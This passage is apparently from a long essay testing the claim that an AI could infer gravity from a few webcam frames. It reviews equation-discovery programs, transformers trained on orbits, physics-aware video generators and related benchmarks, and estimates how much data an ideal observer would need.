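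These results offer much less support for the claim that an AI could infer a theory of gravity from three webcam frames of an apple, because the researchers didn't discover a cause from pixels alone. Bouman and colleagues already knew how light passes a wall, so they could calculate how a hidden person would change the light on the floor, then work backwards from the floor to the person. Poplin's team came closest to a real discovery, since nobody knew there was anything to find. But they chose what to look for and had the correct answer for every photograph in the training set. An AI given three frames of an apple would have no such labels for which theory of gravity is true.

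A defender of the claim could reply that an ideal reasoner would not need this help, because the evidence for a hidden person is so strong. Suppose the person changes 100,000 floor pixels by 0.2 grey levels each, and the noise is independent between pixels with a standard deviation of 2. Each pixel then provides about 0.007 bits of evidence for the correct pattern over no change, or about 700 bits per frame. If a theory took several hundred extra bits to describe, one or two frames would provide enough evidence to offset them.

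This is a good reply, although video compression would reduce the figure. It shows that faint traces can justify quite elaborate theories. However, "a faint wedge of brightness is sweeping across the floor" predicts the same pixels as a theory with a person in it, and probably takes fewer bits to state. The person becomes the better explanation only if the video is long enough to include other evidence of one, such as somebody walking out from behind the wall.

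The precision of these methods also makes measuring one of the apple's missing effects seem less hopeless. Two apples half a metre apart move 78 nanometres closer together during a one-metre fall. At the magnification Davis and colleagues used, that would be 0.0014 pixels, slightly less than the smallest vibration in their table, 0.002 pixels. A laboratory might be able to measure it in a vacuum with a separate close-up camera on each apple, although a single drift is harder to measure than a repeated vibration. But Newton and Einstein both predict this drift, so measuring it would not help distinguish their theories.

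These cases make it more plausible that a machine with extensive background knowledge could learn things from images that nobody meant to show, but less plausible that intelligence could replace that knowledge. A machine trained on the scientific literature would already know about corners, pulses and sensor noise, much as these researchers did, whereas one that had seen only three frames would first have to work out that cameras exist.

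## Programs that recover equations from video

Since 2009, researchers have written programs that take a recording of something moving and return an equation for the motion. Of the systems people have built, these come closest to Yudkowsky's machine with a webcam, because they produce a law of motion and not just a hidden fact such as a pulse. Most of them follow the same sequence:

1. Find the moving object in each frame.
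2. Reduce each frame to a few coordinates, such as the object's horizontal and vertical position.
3. Estimate speeds and accelerations from the changes between frames.
4. Search for a short equation that connects these numbers.
5. Check the equation on motion that the search did not use.

### Finding the equation in a table

Suppose a program has completed the first three steps for a falling apple filmed at ten frames per second. It calculates the apple's speed in each frame from the positions in the frames before and after, and the acceleration from the second difference of the positions.

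| Time (s) | Distance (cm) | Speed (cm/s) | Acceleration (cm/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 98 | 980 |
| 0.2 | 19.6 | 196 | 980 |
| 0.3 | 44.1 | 294 | 980 |
| 0.4 | 78.4 | | |

Sparse regression begins with a library of terms that might appear in the equation. If the library contains a constant, the distance and the speed, the program writes

acceleration = a + b × distance + c × speed

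and looks for values of a, b and c that fit every row. Here a is 980 and the other two are zero, so the acceleration is constant. With real measurements, b and c would come out small but not quite zero. The program would then delete the terms with small coefficients and fit the rest again.

Three frames would supply only the first complete row. A constant acceleration of 980 fits that row, but so does an acceleration equal to 200 times the distance or 10 times the speed. With only that row, the one reason to choose the constant is a preference for simple formulas. The next row rules out the two alternatives, which predict 3,920 and 1,960 rather than 980.

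Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits numerical data, without needing a list of finished terms. The program combines variables, constants and operations such as + and × into random formulas, and scores each by how well it fits the data. It keeps the better ones, alters them slightly or splices two together, and repeats. For the table above, it might start with distance = t + t and end with distance = 490 × t × t.

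In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), Schmidt and Lipson traced how their program reached the formula for an ellipse. It started from x + x − c − y, where c is a constant, and arrived at y·y + c·x·x after 13 changes, 12 of which improved the score. The program had to choose among roughly 10¹⁰⁸ possible formulas, too many to try one by one. It succeeded because a partly correct formula usually scores better than a wrong one, so the program could check its progress.

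### Laws from measured pendulums

Schmidt and Lipson worked with cars sliding between springs on an air track, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the first. Cameras tracked infrared markers on the devices, and the researchers converted the markers' positions into angles and speeds, which they gave the program instead of video. They supplied 556 measurements of the pendulum and 1,520 of the double pendulum, and allowed five operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine.

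The program looked mainly for conserved quantities, which keep the same value as the system moves. But infinitely many useless formulas also stay constant, such as sin²x + cos²x, which always equals 1, so Schmidt and Lipson scored each formula on whether it correctly predicted how fast one variable changes compared with another.

For the pendulum, the program found ω² − 19.6 cos θ, where θ is the angle and ω is how fast it changes. For a pendulum one metre long, that is the energy up to a constant factor, since 19.6 is twice the gravitational acceleration of 9.8 m/s². On 32 processor cores, the search took a few minutes for a single car on springs and 30 to 40 hours for the double pendulum. Starting with terms from the simpler systems' equations cut the double pendulum's time to 7 or 8 hours. Each search returned about ten equations, and the researchers chose the final one by hand.

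The choice of variables largely determined which law the program found. Given only the pendulum's positions, it found the equation of a circle. Given speeds as well, it found the energy, and with accelerations it found Newton's second law. When the researchers removed sine and cosine from the functions it could use, it approximated the energy in powers of the angle.

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their program made these discoveries "without any prior knowledge about physics". Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, argued that this appears to be false. They proved that the published scoring formula gives every candidate the same score for systems with more than two variables, so the program must have used a different formula. In the most likely version, one choice of sign builds in a consequence of Hamilton's equations,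 which restate Newtonian mechanics in terms of energy, and the other builds in Newton's second law.

The criticism is weaker for the sign that gives the energy version. For a single moving part, that version only requires the formula's value to stay constant over time, as any search for conserved quantities must. With the other sign, the score contains Newton's second law, so the method can hardly be said to start without knowledge of physics.

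### From frames to coordinates

In *Visual Physics* (2019), Chari, Talegaonkar and colleagues started from video, using an object detector already trained on other pictures to find a ball in each frame. A neural network then compressed each toss into three numbers and used them to predict the ball's position at another time. The network was given no information about velocity, but in simulated tosses two of the numbers came to track the ball's horizontal and vertical starting speeds, while the third stayed constant. Software based on Schmidt and Lipson's method then found the standard equations for a thrown ball.

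Chari and colleagues used 600 simulated videos for each type of motion, with 150 frames in each video of a toss. They also filmed 411 real tosses and recovered the right form of equation, but the value for gravity was off by about 7%, which they attribute partly to detection errors and air resistance. The network needed many tosses to learn which quantities differ from one toss to another, though measuring gravity alone does not take hundreds of videos.

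*Symbolic Pregression* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2020) used no detector. Its simulated videos showed a rocket moving in front of a still background. One network reduced each frame to a few numbers, a second redrew the frame from those numbers, and a third predicted the next frame's numbers from those of the previous two frames.

Accurate prediction alone doesn't identify the simple coordinates, because a network can scramble them and predict the frames just as well with a suitably scrambled law. There are also far more scrambled versions than simple ones. Udrescu and Tegmark therefore penalised complicated rules of motion, which gave the system an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. With this bias, the system recovered straight coordinates even from badly warped video and learned to ignore up to ten smaller rockets added as distractions.

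The complexity penalty applied to the law of motion but not to the networks that translate between coordinates and pixels. Those networks correspond to the bridge rule in Solomonoff induction. Leaving them out is sensible for someone who already knows that the video contains a simple law, but it does not count the length of what may be the longest part of the description.

Udrescu and Tegmark generated 100 to 150 videos of about 30 frames for each type of motion. Their program recovered all five laws used to generate the videos, apart from a small error in one constant. It gave gravity as 1 instead of 5 because it used its own scale.

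*Uncovering Closed-form Governing Equations of Nonlinear Dynamics from Videos* (Luan, Liu and Sun, 2021) describes a system that searches for coordinates and an equation together. The system uses sparse regression and redraws neighbouring frames from the motion its equation predicts. A bad equation produces inaccurate frames, so the system revises both the equation and the coordinates. *Distilling Governing Laws and Source Input for Dynamical Systems from Videos* (Luan, Liu and Sun, 2022) extends this method to simulated systems of one or two masses pushed by an unknown force.

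| Work | Data | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Lipson (2009) | 556 measurements of a pendulum; 1,520 of a double pendulum | Angles and speeds, five operations, a score for meaningful laws |
| Chari and colleagues (2019) | 600 simulated videos per motion; 411 real tosses | A trained detector, one chosen object, a side view |
| Udrescu and Tegmark (2020) | 100–150 simulated videos per motion | One object of fixed shape, a still background, a second-order law (each frame follows from the last two) |
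| Luan and colleagues (2021) | Videos of one moving object | A constant background, motion parallel to the picture, a library of terms |
| Luan and colleagues (2022) | Simulated videos of one or two masses | A library of terms, motion parallel to the picture, the same unknown force in every recording |

All the video systems used a fixed camera, which made the task much easier because anything that moved in the picture was also moving in the real world.

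### How many variables there are

A program can't search for an equation until it has the quantities the equation should relate. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, a 2023 review, calls identifying these quantities the main problem and notes that most equation-discovery programs rely on people to specify them.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, tried to find how many variables describe a system's state from video alone. A picture of a pendulum may have a million pixels, but two numbers, its angle and how fast that angle is changing, determine what it does next. A double pendulum needs four. Chen and colleagues estimated this number, and proposed candidate variables, for systems ranging from elastic double pendulums to flames.

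Even with the right number of variables, many different sets of them describe the same motion, as *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) points out. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) narrows the choice by requiring variables that change smoothly, which makes them easier to analyse. Human scientists still have to justify and verify the analysis.

### What 2025 and 2026 added

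Recent programs use more background knowledge in the search. *Physics-Grounded Motion Forecasting via Equation Discovery for Trajectory-Guided Image-to-Video Generation* (2025) adds retrieval-based pre-training to an ordinary evolutionary search. On classical physics problems, this method found equations closer to the true ones than the same kind of search did without the pre-training. It also did better than a system in which a language model proposes the first equations. The method is meant to make objects in AI-generated video move realistically.

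*Pixel2Phys* (2026) puts a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, at the centre of the process. Its tests cover five simulated types of object motion, physical fields, and real recordings of scientific phenomena. One measure is whether the program finds every term in the true equation. One of the five types of motion is the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard textbook example, and the large amount of scientific writing GPT-4o was trained on may well have included its equation. Such training makes the model a more useful tool, but it also makes the program's success weaker evidence that a machine could find an unfamiliar law from pixels.

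### The comparison with three frames

*Visual Physics* used 90,000 frames of simulated tosses, 30,000 times as many as the three in Yudkowsky's sentence. The smallest set Chari and colleagues tried had 200 videos, or 30,000 frames. Udrescu and Tegmark used 3,000 to 5,000 frames for each type of motion, at least 1,000 times as many as Yudkowsky's three.

These numbers don't establish the minimum a better system would need. Simulated video is easy to generate, so the researchers had little reason to use less of it, and Udrescu and Tegmark's networks had to learn from scratch what a rocket looks like. A machine that already recognised objects could skip most of that learning. In the apple table, five positions were enough to recover the equation.

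The type of law recovered is a more serious difference. Udrescu and Tegmark's equation for gravity describes only the rocket's constant acceleration, so even a perfect version of the program, given a long video of a falling apple, would not distinguish Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's.

### Whether narrow programs support the webcam claim

In *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, SforSingularity (2009), a user of the discussion site LessWrong, responded to a reader of *That Alien Message* who had asked for a proof of concept. The post offered Schmidt and Lipson's paper, which had come out four months earlier. SforSingularity granted that the pendulum was an easy system and that the program was no superintelligence. But a fairly simple program had found the conserved quantity in hours or less, and SforSingularity argued that a person would need years to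 find it by hand from the same numbers. The post concluded that people should give more credence to the idea that a superintelligence could think of general relativity, and notice that it fits a falling apple, in under a second.

SilasBarta, another user, replied that in a demonstration like this, researchers can give a machine 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis and then celebrate when it finds the last one. The researchers had already reduced the scene to a few variables. They had chosen heavy objects and short recordings, so air resistance hardly mattered, and had told the program to look for conserved quantities, which works for that system but not in most situations. SilasBarta thought that most of the work is done by the time someone has learned enough to think of the right hypothesis.

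Yudkowsky agreed with SilasBarta. He wrote that the result did not support what he had said about a Bayesian superintelligence, and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". Michael Vassar thought the result might still support it a little, since even early computers' superiority at arithmetic provides some support.

The 89 bits were a figure of speech, and taken literally they understate the program's contribution. Choosing one formula from 10¹⁰⁸ takes about 359 bits. Many of those formulas are equivalent, so the figure should be lower, but the program clearly did more than find one last bit. SilasBarta's underlying complaint, about who had chosen the variables and operations, still stands.

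Udrescu and Tegmark's system later addressed part of that complaint by finding its own coordinates, though only for one simulated rocket at a time. SforSingularity had guessed that a program could recover equations from video of bouncing balls, pendulums and springs.

The two users also disagreed about air resistance. SforSingularity predicted that the Cornell program could handle a significant amount of it, while SilasBarta predicted that the program would fail given only the same measurements and the same instruction to look for conserved quantities. *Visual Physics* provides only partial, indirect evidence, because its system looked for equations of motion rather than conserved quantities. In simulations, the system recovered a steadily decaying oscillation. In the real tosses, where drag was smaller and irregular, it found the equation without drag and got gravity slightly wrong.

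SforSingularity was happy to give a superintelligence a strong bias towards laws that people already believe. SilasBarta answered that the machine might not know when those laws apply, or which objects to watch to check them. Another user, Douglas Knight, thought we have forgotten which steps in the history of physics were hard. Heavy objects were cheap in the ancient world, and it is easy to time a ball rolling down a slope, yet apparently no one worked out that projectiles follow parabolas until Galileo.

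Vassar's answer seems the best of these. The programs are good evidence that a machine can search formulas much faster than a person once it has suitable variables. Given video of a falling apple, though, they would complete only the first step of Yudkowsky's route to general relativity, and none of them attempts the later steps.

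## Whether networks trained to predict motion learn its laws

Equation-finding programs return a formula because their designers built them to look for one. Most AI systems today are neural networks, which adjust their internal numbers over a huge set of examples until they predict well, without being told to look for a law. A network that can predict how things move may have learned the law behind the motion, or only how to extend the path an object has followed so far.

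Astronomy has a famous example of the difference. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Its distance from the Sun is

r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos φ)

where φ is the planet's angle around the orbit, measured from its closest point to the Sun, and a and e describe the ellipse's size and shape. An astronomer who has fitted a and e to a planet's past positions can predict its future ones very accurately. Newton's law gives the planet's acceleration instead, which is GM/r² towards the Sun, where M is the Sun's mass. The ellipse follows from this law, but so do the fall of an apple and the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway round.

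Yudkowsky describes a machine that reaches general relativity by identifying action at a distance as a flaw in Newton's law and searching for a better theory. A machine that had only learned to extend ellipses could not take this route, because it would have no law of force to improve.

### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict planets' orbits, as Kepler's laws do, would also learn Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded each system as a list of 1,000 positions, either a week or six months apart. They left out the planets' very weak pull on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse.

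The network was a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, with 109 million adjustable numbers. Chatbots predict the next word from a fixed vocabulary, so Vafa and colleagues cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated the bins as words. The trained network predicted orbits in solar systems it had never seen, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

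They then tested whether the network had a Newtonian world model, meaning an internal representation of how planets move that it could also use for other tasks. Their test, the inductive bias probe, relies on the fact that a few examples never determine the answer for a new case. A learner has to extend them somehow, and the way it does so reveals its inductive bias. The probe has four steps:

1. Invent a quantity that depends only on a planet's state, which in Newton's theory consists of the masses, relative position and relative velocity.
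2. Train a copy of the network on 100 examples of that quantity.
3. Record what the copy predicts for other orbits.
4. Repeat with 100 invented quantities.

The network tended to give similar predictions for planets in very different Newtonian states, and different predictions for planets in similar states. If it represented orbits by their Newtonian state, planets in nearly the same state would get nearly the same prediction.

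Vafa and colleagues also gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's planets and trained it to predict the force at the rest. Its predictions were poor. A simple method that averaged the forces at the two most similar labelled points did well when it could compare points by their true state, so 1% was enough for a learner with the right representation.

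They next trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to m₁m₂/r². One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a model with access to the true state. Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, so the individual formulas probably mean little. But if the network had been applying one law, all five samples should have given the same formula.

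A planet's path doesn't depend on its own mass, so its positions cannot reveal the force on it. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled each planet's forces so the largest was 1, which removes the mass. In the larger test, they added two force values from every test orbit to the training data. They also trained a network on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Symbolic regression then gave the force as m₁/eʳ, which at least weakens with distance but is still not Newton's law.

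Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such a network instead learns enough to predict the next step, which is all its training rewards. Networks trained on lists of moves predicted legal moves about 90% of the time or more. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one.

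The error bound for Solomonoff induction likewise guarantees good predictions, but not that the true law gets the highest probability. Vafa and colleagues note that earlier researchers used a neural network to recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but those researchers had built his laws of motion into the network.

### Three changes that brought out the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure and found three problems, each of which they could fix.

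One was the use of bins to represent positions. At the start of training, each of the 7,000 bins gets its own random list of numbers, so two neighbouring bins have no more in common than two at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from examples which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had trained and found that it had only partly learned this. The best estimate of a bin's position from a weighted sum of its numbers had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the network could not work out r, let alone GM/r².

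In a simpler test, with a point moving back and forth along a line, doubling the number of bins made the error in this internal map about 2.5 times larger, while doubling the training data made it only about 2.2 times smaller. Dropping the bins and giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers solved the problem. This builds in the fact that similar numbers mean nearby places, but gives the network no information about gravity.

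Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers and found that they worked less well. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because the network generates an orbit by feeding each prediction back in as input, so its errors accumulate. Bins reduce this accumulation because a slightly wrong prediction often still falls in the right bin. With ordinary numbers, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

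Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, but scored the network's predictions against the true next position. The network learned to correct small errors in its input, and with the right amount of noise it predicted orbits more accurately than a network with bins, regardless of the amount of training data. Adding noise builds in almost no physics except the assumption that small changes in past positions should change future positions only slightly.

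These two changes produced accurate orbits but not Newton's law. The network still received up to 100 past positions and, much as Kepler had, fitted an ellipse to them. The ellipse's dimensions could be calculated almost perfectly from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, with an R² of about 0.998, while the R² for the force was only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the latest two positions, the results reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

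The reason lies in how Newton's law determines the next position. If Δt is the time between positions, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

This is the second difference from the falling apple, rearranged to predict the next position. Suppose GM is 1, Δt is 0.2, and a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). If it carried on in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by 1 × 0.2², or 0.04, so it reaches (0.980, 0.199) instead. The straight-line part is simple arithmetic, so only the pull is hard to compute. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so a network that is given only two practically has to learn how the pull depends on position.

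This third change supplies much more physics than the other two. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that forces determine acceleration. Someone who thought that forces determine speed, as many people did before Galileo and Newton, would have chosen one. Udrescu and Tegmark built the same knowledge into their program by having it predict each frame from the previous two.

Liu and colleagues also used the same GM for every orbit, so the pull depended only on the planet's position. The stars in Vafa's simulations varied tenfold in mass, so the network would need at least three positions, rather than two, to work out how strong the pull was.

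A weighted sum that matches the force shows that the network contains the information, but not that it would use the information for a new task, which is what Vafa's probe measures. To find such a sum, researchers must also already know which quantity to look for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a fully automatic physicist would need another mechanism to turn the network's numbers into a formula.

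The network given 100 positions made better long-range predictions than the one given two, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out errors. So training only for accuracy favored a network that didn't represent the force. This weakens the hope that better prediction alone will lead to deeper laws. A preference for short descriptions might correct this, since one law covers every orbit, but ordinary training doesn't measure description length.

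### Video models outside their training range

Both studies gave the network the planets' coordinates. A network that learns from video has to find the objects in the pixels before it can learn how they move.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on simulated balls that rolled at a steady speed, collided, or fell in a curve. Each generator received the first three frames and had to produce the rest of a 32-frame video. In the steady-speed test, the largest model, trained on 3 million videos, had an average velocity error of 0.012 for speeds and sizes within its training range, close to the measuring method's own error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large, and more data or a larger model did not reduce it.

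The generators seemed to copy the most similar training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model could make a slow ball reverse direction partway through. When examples conflicted, the models matched colour, then size, then speed, then shape, so a model trained only on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball.

More data did help with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues made scenes in which four objects, chosen from a set of eight, fell and collided, and they kept some combinations out of the training set. Training on ten times as much data cut the share of physically implausible videos from 67% to 10%.

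### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had better results in a more recent study, *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* They further trained six existing video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training score measured only how well the generated video matched the simulated one, and contained no equation of motion. Before this extra training, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

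Besides the first frame, each generator received a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, a list of the ceiling's movements sampled 120 times a second, and two lengths that determine how fast the lamp swings. The generators therefore did not have to infer what was causing the lamp's motion.

The two stated lengths had little effect because the generators were taking the length from the picture. Li and colleagues replaced a short lamp's stated lengths with a long lamp's, which should have made the lamp swing 17% more slowly if the model was using those numbers. With Wan, the most accurate of the six generators, the change was typically about 0.3%.

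Li and colleagues devised three tiers of tests, each of which depends on a finer detail of the motion:

1. The lamp swings most when the shaking matches its natural rhythm.
2. The rod keeps the lamp on a circle, so it rises at both ends of each swing.
3. Large swings take longer than small ones.

The third effect, called softening, occurs because gravity pulls a pendulum back with a force proportional to sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical. At small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ, but at 60° it is 17% smaller. The time for a full swing is about

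T = 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ₀²/16)

where L is the pendulum's length and θ₀ is the largest angle, in radians. A swing of 60° takes about 7% longer than a swing of 10°.

All six generators passed the first tier. Five passed the second, and the same five passed the third provided they were first given two seconds of a true swing. Softening accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos, and most of that came from the 1% of two-second clips with swings beyond 45°. A network could have ignored softening and scored only very slightly worse in training.

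One possible explanation is that the generators copied the rhythm of the two seconds they were given. To test this, Li and colleagues gave them a false swing that ended in the same position but had no softening. The generators still produced most of the softening in the video that followed.

Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the generated motion obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the network. This standard is weaker than Vafa's, since a network that continues ellipses in unseen solar systems would also meet it. However, they tested a wide variety of cases. When they halved, switched or stopped the shaking midway, Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 tests. It also made a lamp in a real photograph swing with the right timing, and four of the six generators gave nearly correct rhythms for lamps shorter or longer than any in the training videos.

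That last result seems to conflict with Kang's finding that video models fail outside their training range. Pretraining may explain the difference, because Kang's generators started from scratch while Li's had already learned from large collections of other videos. Li and colleagues tested this by training two networks on the lamp videos without that pretraining, although both used a pretrained program to compress the pictures. Both networks learned softening and matched ordinary test videos more closely than Wan did, but they usually failed with new lengths and merged three lamps into one. The networks could learn the law in a familiar scene from the lamp videos, but they apparently needed pretraining to apply it in unfamiliar ones.

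### What a single frame leaves out

Without the two-second history, only Wan reproduced the softening, in three of four runs with different random starting noise. Another generator, Hunyuan, had the second-lowest error in ordinary tests. It had learned the law but could not infer from one frame how to start the motion. Given a single frame of a lamp at 60°, it left the lamp motionless in mid-air. Given two seconds of a swing that ended in the same position, it swung the lamp correctly, including the softening.

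*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. A world model needs dynamics, the rules for how things change, and a state to apply them to. The state includes velocity and acceleration, which a single observation does not contain. A photograph of a lamp at 60° could show it at rest, on its way up or on its way down.

Wan succeeded because it treated the lamp as starting from rest. Every training video had started that way, though with the lamp hanging almost straight down. The lamps in Li's test also started from rest, so this was correct. But a photograph of a lamp in mid-swing could look exactly the same, and Wan would then have predicted the wrong motion.

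As with the apple, the picture does not show the true scale or the strength of gravity, and a pendulum's period depends on both. The generators could predict the period from the pixels alone because every training video had the same scale (20.4 millimetres per pixel), the same frame rate and the Earth's gravity. Li and colleagues assumed the same scale for the real photograph.

A trained network can infer a great deal about a scene from a single frame, but only by relying on what was true of the scenes it was trained on.

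### General-purpose video generators

Video generators that haven't been specially trained on one kind of scene still do badly at mechanics. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used separate vision programs to measure the position, size and speed of objects in generated videos, then checked the measurements against physical laws. It tested six models on 600 scenes in October 2026, with scores from 0 to 100. Seedance 2.5 did best overall.

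| Scores when starting from an image | Following the prompt | Steady motion and persistence of objects | Mechanics and conservation laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 96.8 | 54.4 | 29.0 |
| Wan2.2 | 88.6 | 52.6 | 23.6 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 19.5 |

Seedance 2.5 got the benchmark's highest mechanics score, 30.0, when working from text alone. The researchers set by hand the thresholds that turn measurements into scores, so a score of 30 does not mean that a model obeyed 30% of the laws. The scores still allow comparisons between skills, and the models are far better at producing the requested scene than at conserving its energy and momentum.

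Li and colleagues used the same version of Wan, Wan2.2, for their training on lamps. Its low score here is consistent with their result, because Wan could not generate a properly swinging lamp before that training either. Together, the results suggest that general video training gives a network a good basis for learning a particular kind of motion but doesn't teach it the motion itself.

*Apple-π* (2026), another benchmark, found that video models had more trouble when a scene involved several laws in turn, such as when a ball falls, hits something and rolls away. The ball's speed and direction at the end of each stage determine how the next begins. The models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws.

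*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 works, attributes such failures to the models being "conditional-distribution samplers rather than physical-evolution solvers". This means they produce what usually comes next in their training videos and do not solve equations. That fits Kang's results well, but Li's study shows that the distinction isn't absolute. If the inputs fully determine what happens next, a model that imitates the training videos perfectly must follow the same dynamics as a solver. Real networks imitate imperfectly, and the survey's description is most accurate for rare events and unfamiliar scenes.

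### Detecting impossible events

Generating a video requires a network to get every pixel right, including many that have nothing to do with physics. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) studied V-JEPA, a network developed at Meta that avoids this requirement, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA turns a video into a more abstract set of numbers and predicts the numbers for hidden parts of the video. Because it learns how to compute these numbers while learning to predict them, it can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact pattern of leaves in the wind. The training is called self-supervised because nobody labels the videos.

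The researchers tested V-JEPA with a method psychologists use on infants. They showed it pairs of videos that were identical except that one contained an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The network passed if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video. Guessing would be right half the time. V-JEPA was right 98% of the time on one set of tests, 66% on a second and 62% on a third. A network that predicted pixels and two language models that accept video did little better than chance, though all of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

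V-JEPA was best at detecting when objects vanished or changed shape. On gravity, it scored about 75% in one set of tests, compared with 55% for untrained networks, but showed no clear gain in another. It was close to chance on collisions and on objects passing through each other. Li's study also found errors in brief contacts. When a version of Wan was trained on a rocking block, the block it generated lost less than a third of the speed it should have each time it hit the floor. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a system may need to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

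These results show that a network can learn some regularities of the physical world without anyone building them in. But these regularities are about as basic as "objects do not vanish", and detecting a violation is much easier than finding a law. A network could learn that unsupported objects fall without representing how fast they fall.

### How much video the networks needed

The amounts of training data are far larger than three frames.

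| Work | Training data | Frames or positions |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | 10 million solar systems | 10 billion positions |
| Kang and colleagues | 3 million videos | 96 million frames |
| Garrido and colleagues, smallest set | 128 hours of video | About 14 million frames at 30 a second |
| Li and colleagues | 5,206 videos, after pretraining | 1.5 million frames |

Some of these networks could probably have learned from less video. Garrido and colleagues cut V-JEPA's training set from about 15 years of video to 128 hours, and the network still detected more than 70% of the violations of each kind in one set of tests. They used the same amount of computing, so the network went through the smaller set about 2,000 times. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's argument that a mind can learn more from a small amount of data by spending longer on it.

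This must have a limit, because repetition cannot add situations that the videos don't contain. Three frames of an apple would give Liu's network only one training example, and many different rules would fit that example however many times the network trained on it.

Once trained, Kang's generators needed only three frames to continue a video of a familiar kind, and Wan sometimes needed only one. Those frames showed where things were and how they were moving, while the rules of motion came from millions of earlier frames. A superintelligence that had already watched a great deal of video might also need very little time to understand a new scene. It would still need other evidence for general relativity. The orbits, balls and lamps in these experiments were all simulated with Newtonian mechanics, so even a perfect learner could not have found Einstein's theory in them.

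## Tests in which a system must find laws it has not been told

Unlike networks trained only on Newtonian simulations, large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, have been trained on so much text about physics that they can state general relativity without any images. To test whether an LLM can discover a law, researchers must use one that was absent from its training data. Some simulate worlds with altered physics, and others train models only on texts written before a famous discovery.

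### What a convincing test needs

1. The tester has worked out what an ideal observer could conclude from the same data. If two laws predict identical frames, a system that fails to choose between them has done nothing wrong, and one that chooses correctly has guessed or remembered.
2. The tester has listed everything else the system received, including its training data, the choice of variables and any hints. SilasBarta's complaint about the pendulum program was that its designers had supplied most of the answer this way.
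3. The system cannot have read the law in its training data.
4. The law works in new cases, preferably outside the range of the data that the system used to find it.
5. The system uses the law. An LLM can write down a correct formula and then ignore it when it has to predict or plan something.
6. The tester varies the amount of data and records how often the system succeeds with each amount. Otherwise a system that needs a dozen frames can get the same score as one that needs a million.

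### Telling two force laws apart

Suppose a simulated world contains a heavy body, fixed in place, that pulls a light probe towards it with an acceleration of k/rⁿ, where r is the distance between them and k is an unknown strength. The system has to decide whether n is 2 or 2.1. A system answering from memory would say 2, so the tester sets n to 2.1.

Three frames of the probe cannot settle this, because either law can match a single acceleration with a suitable k. The observer needs accelerations at two distances, r₁ and r₂, because k cancels from their ratio:

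a₁ / a₂ = (r₂ / r₁)ⁿ

If r₂ is twice r₁, the ratio is 4 when n is 2 and about 4.29 when n is 2.1, a difference of 7%.

As with the apple, let the camera locate the probe to within 0.1 pixels, which makes the error in a second difference 0.245 pixels. If the tester spaces the frames so that the second difference is about 5 pixels at either distance, each set of three frames measures the acceleration to within about 5%. With m sets at each distance and independent errors, the evidence for the right law over the wrong one is, on average,

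1.44 × m × (ln(r₂ / r₁))² bits

Ten bits of evidence would turn even odds into odds of about 1,000 to 1. The table shows how many frames an ideal observer needs to gather that much evidence.

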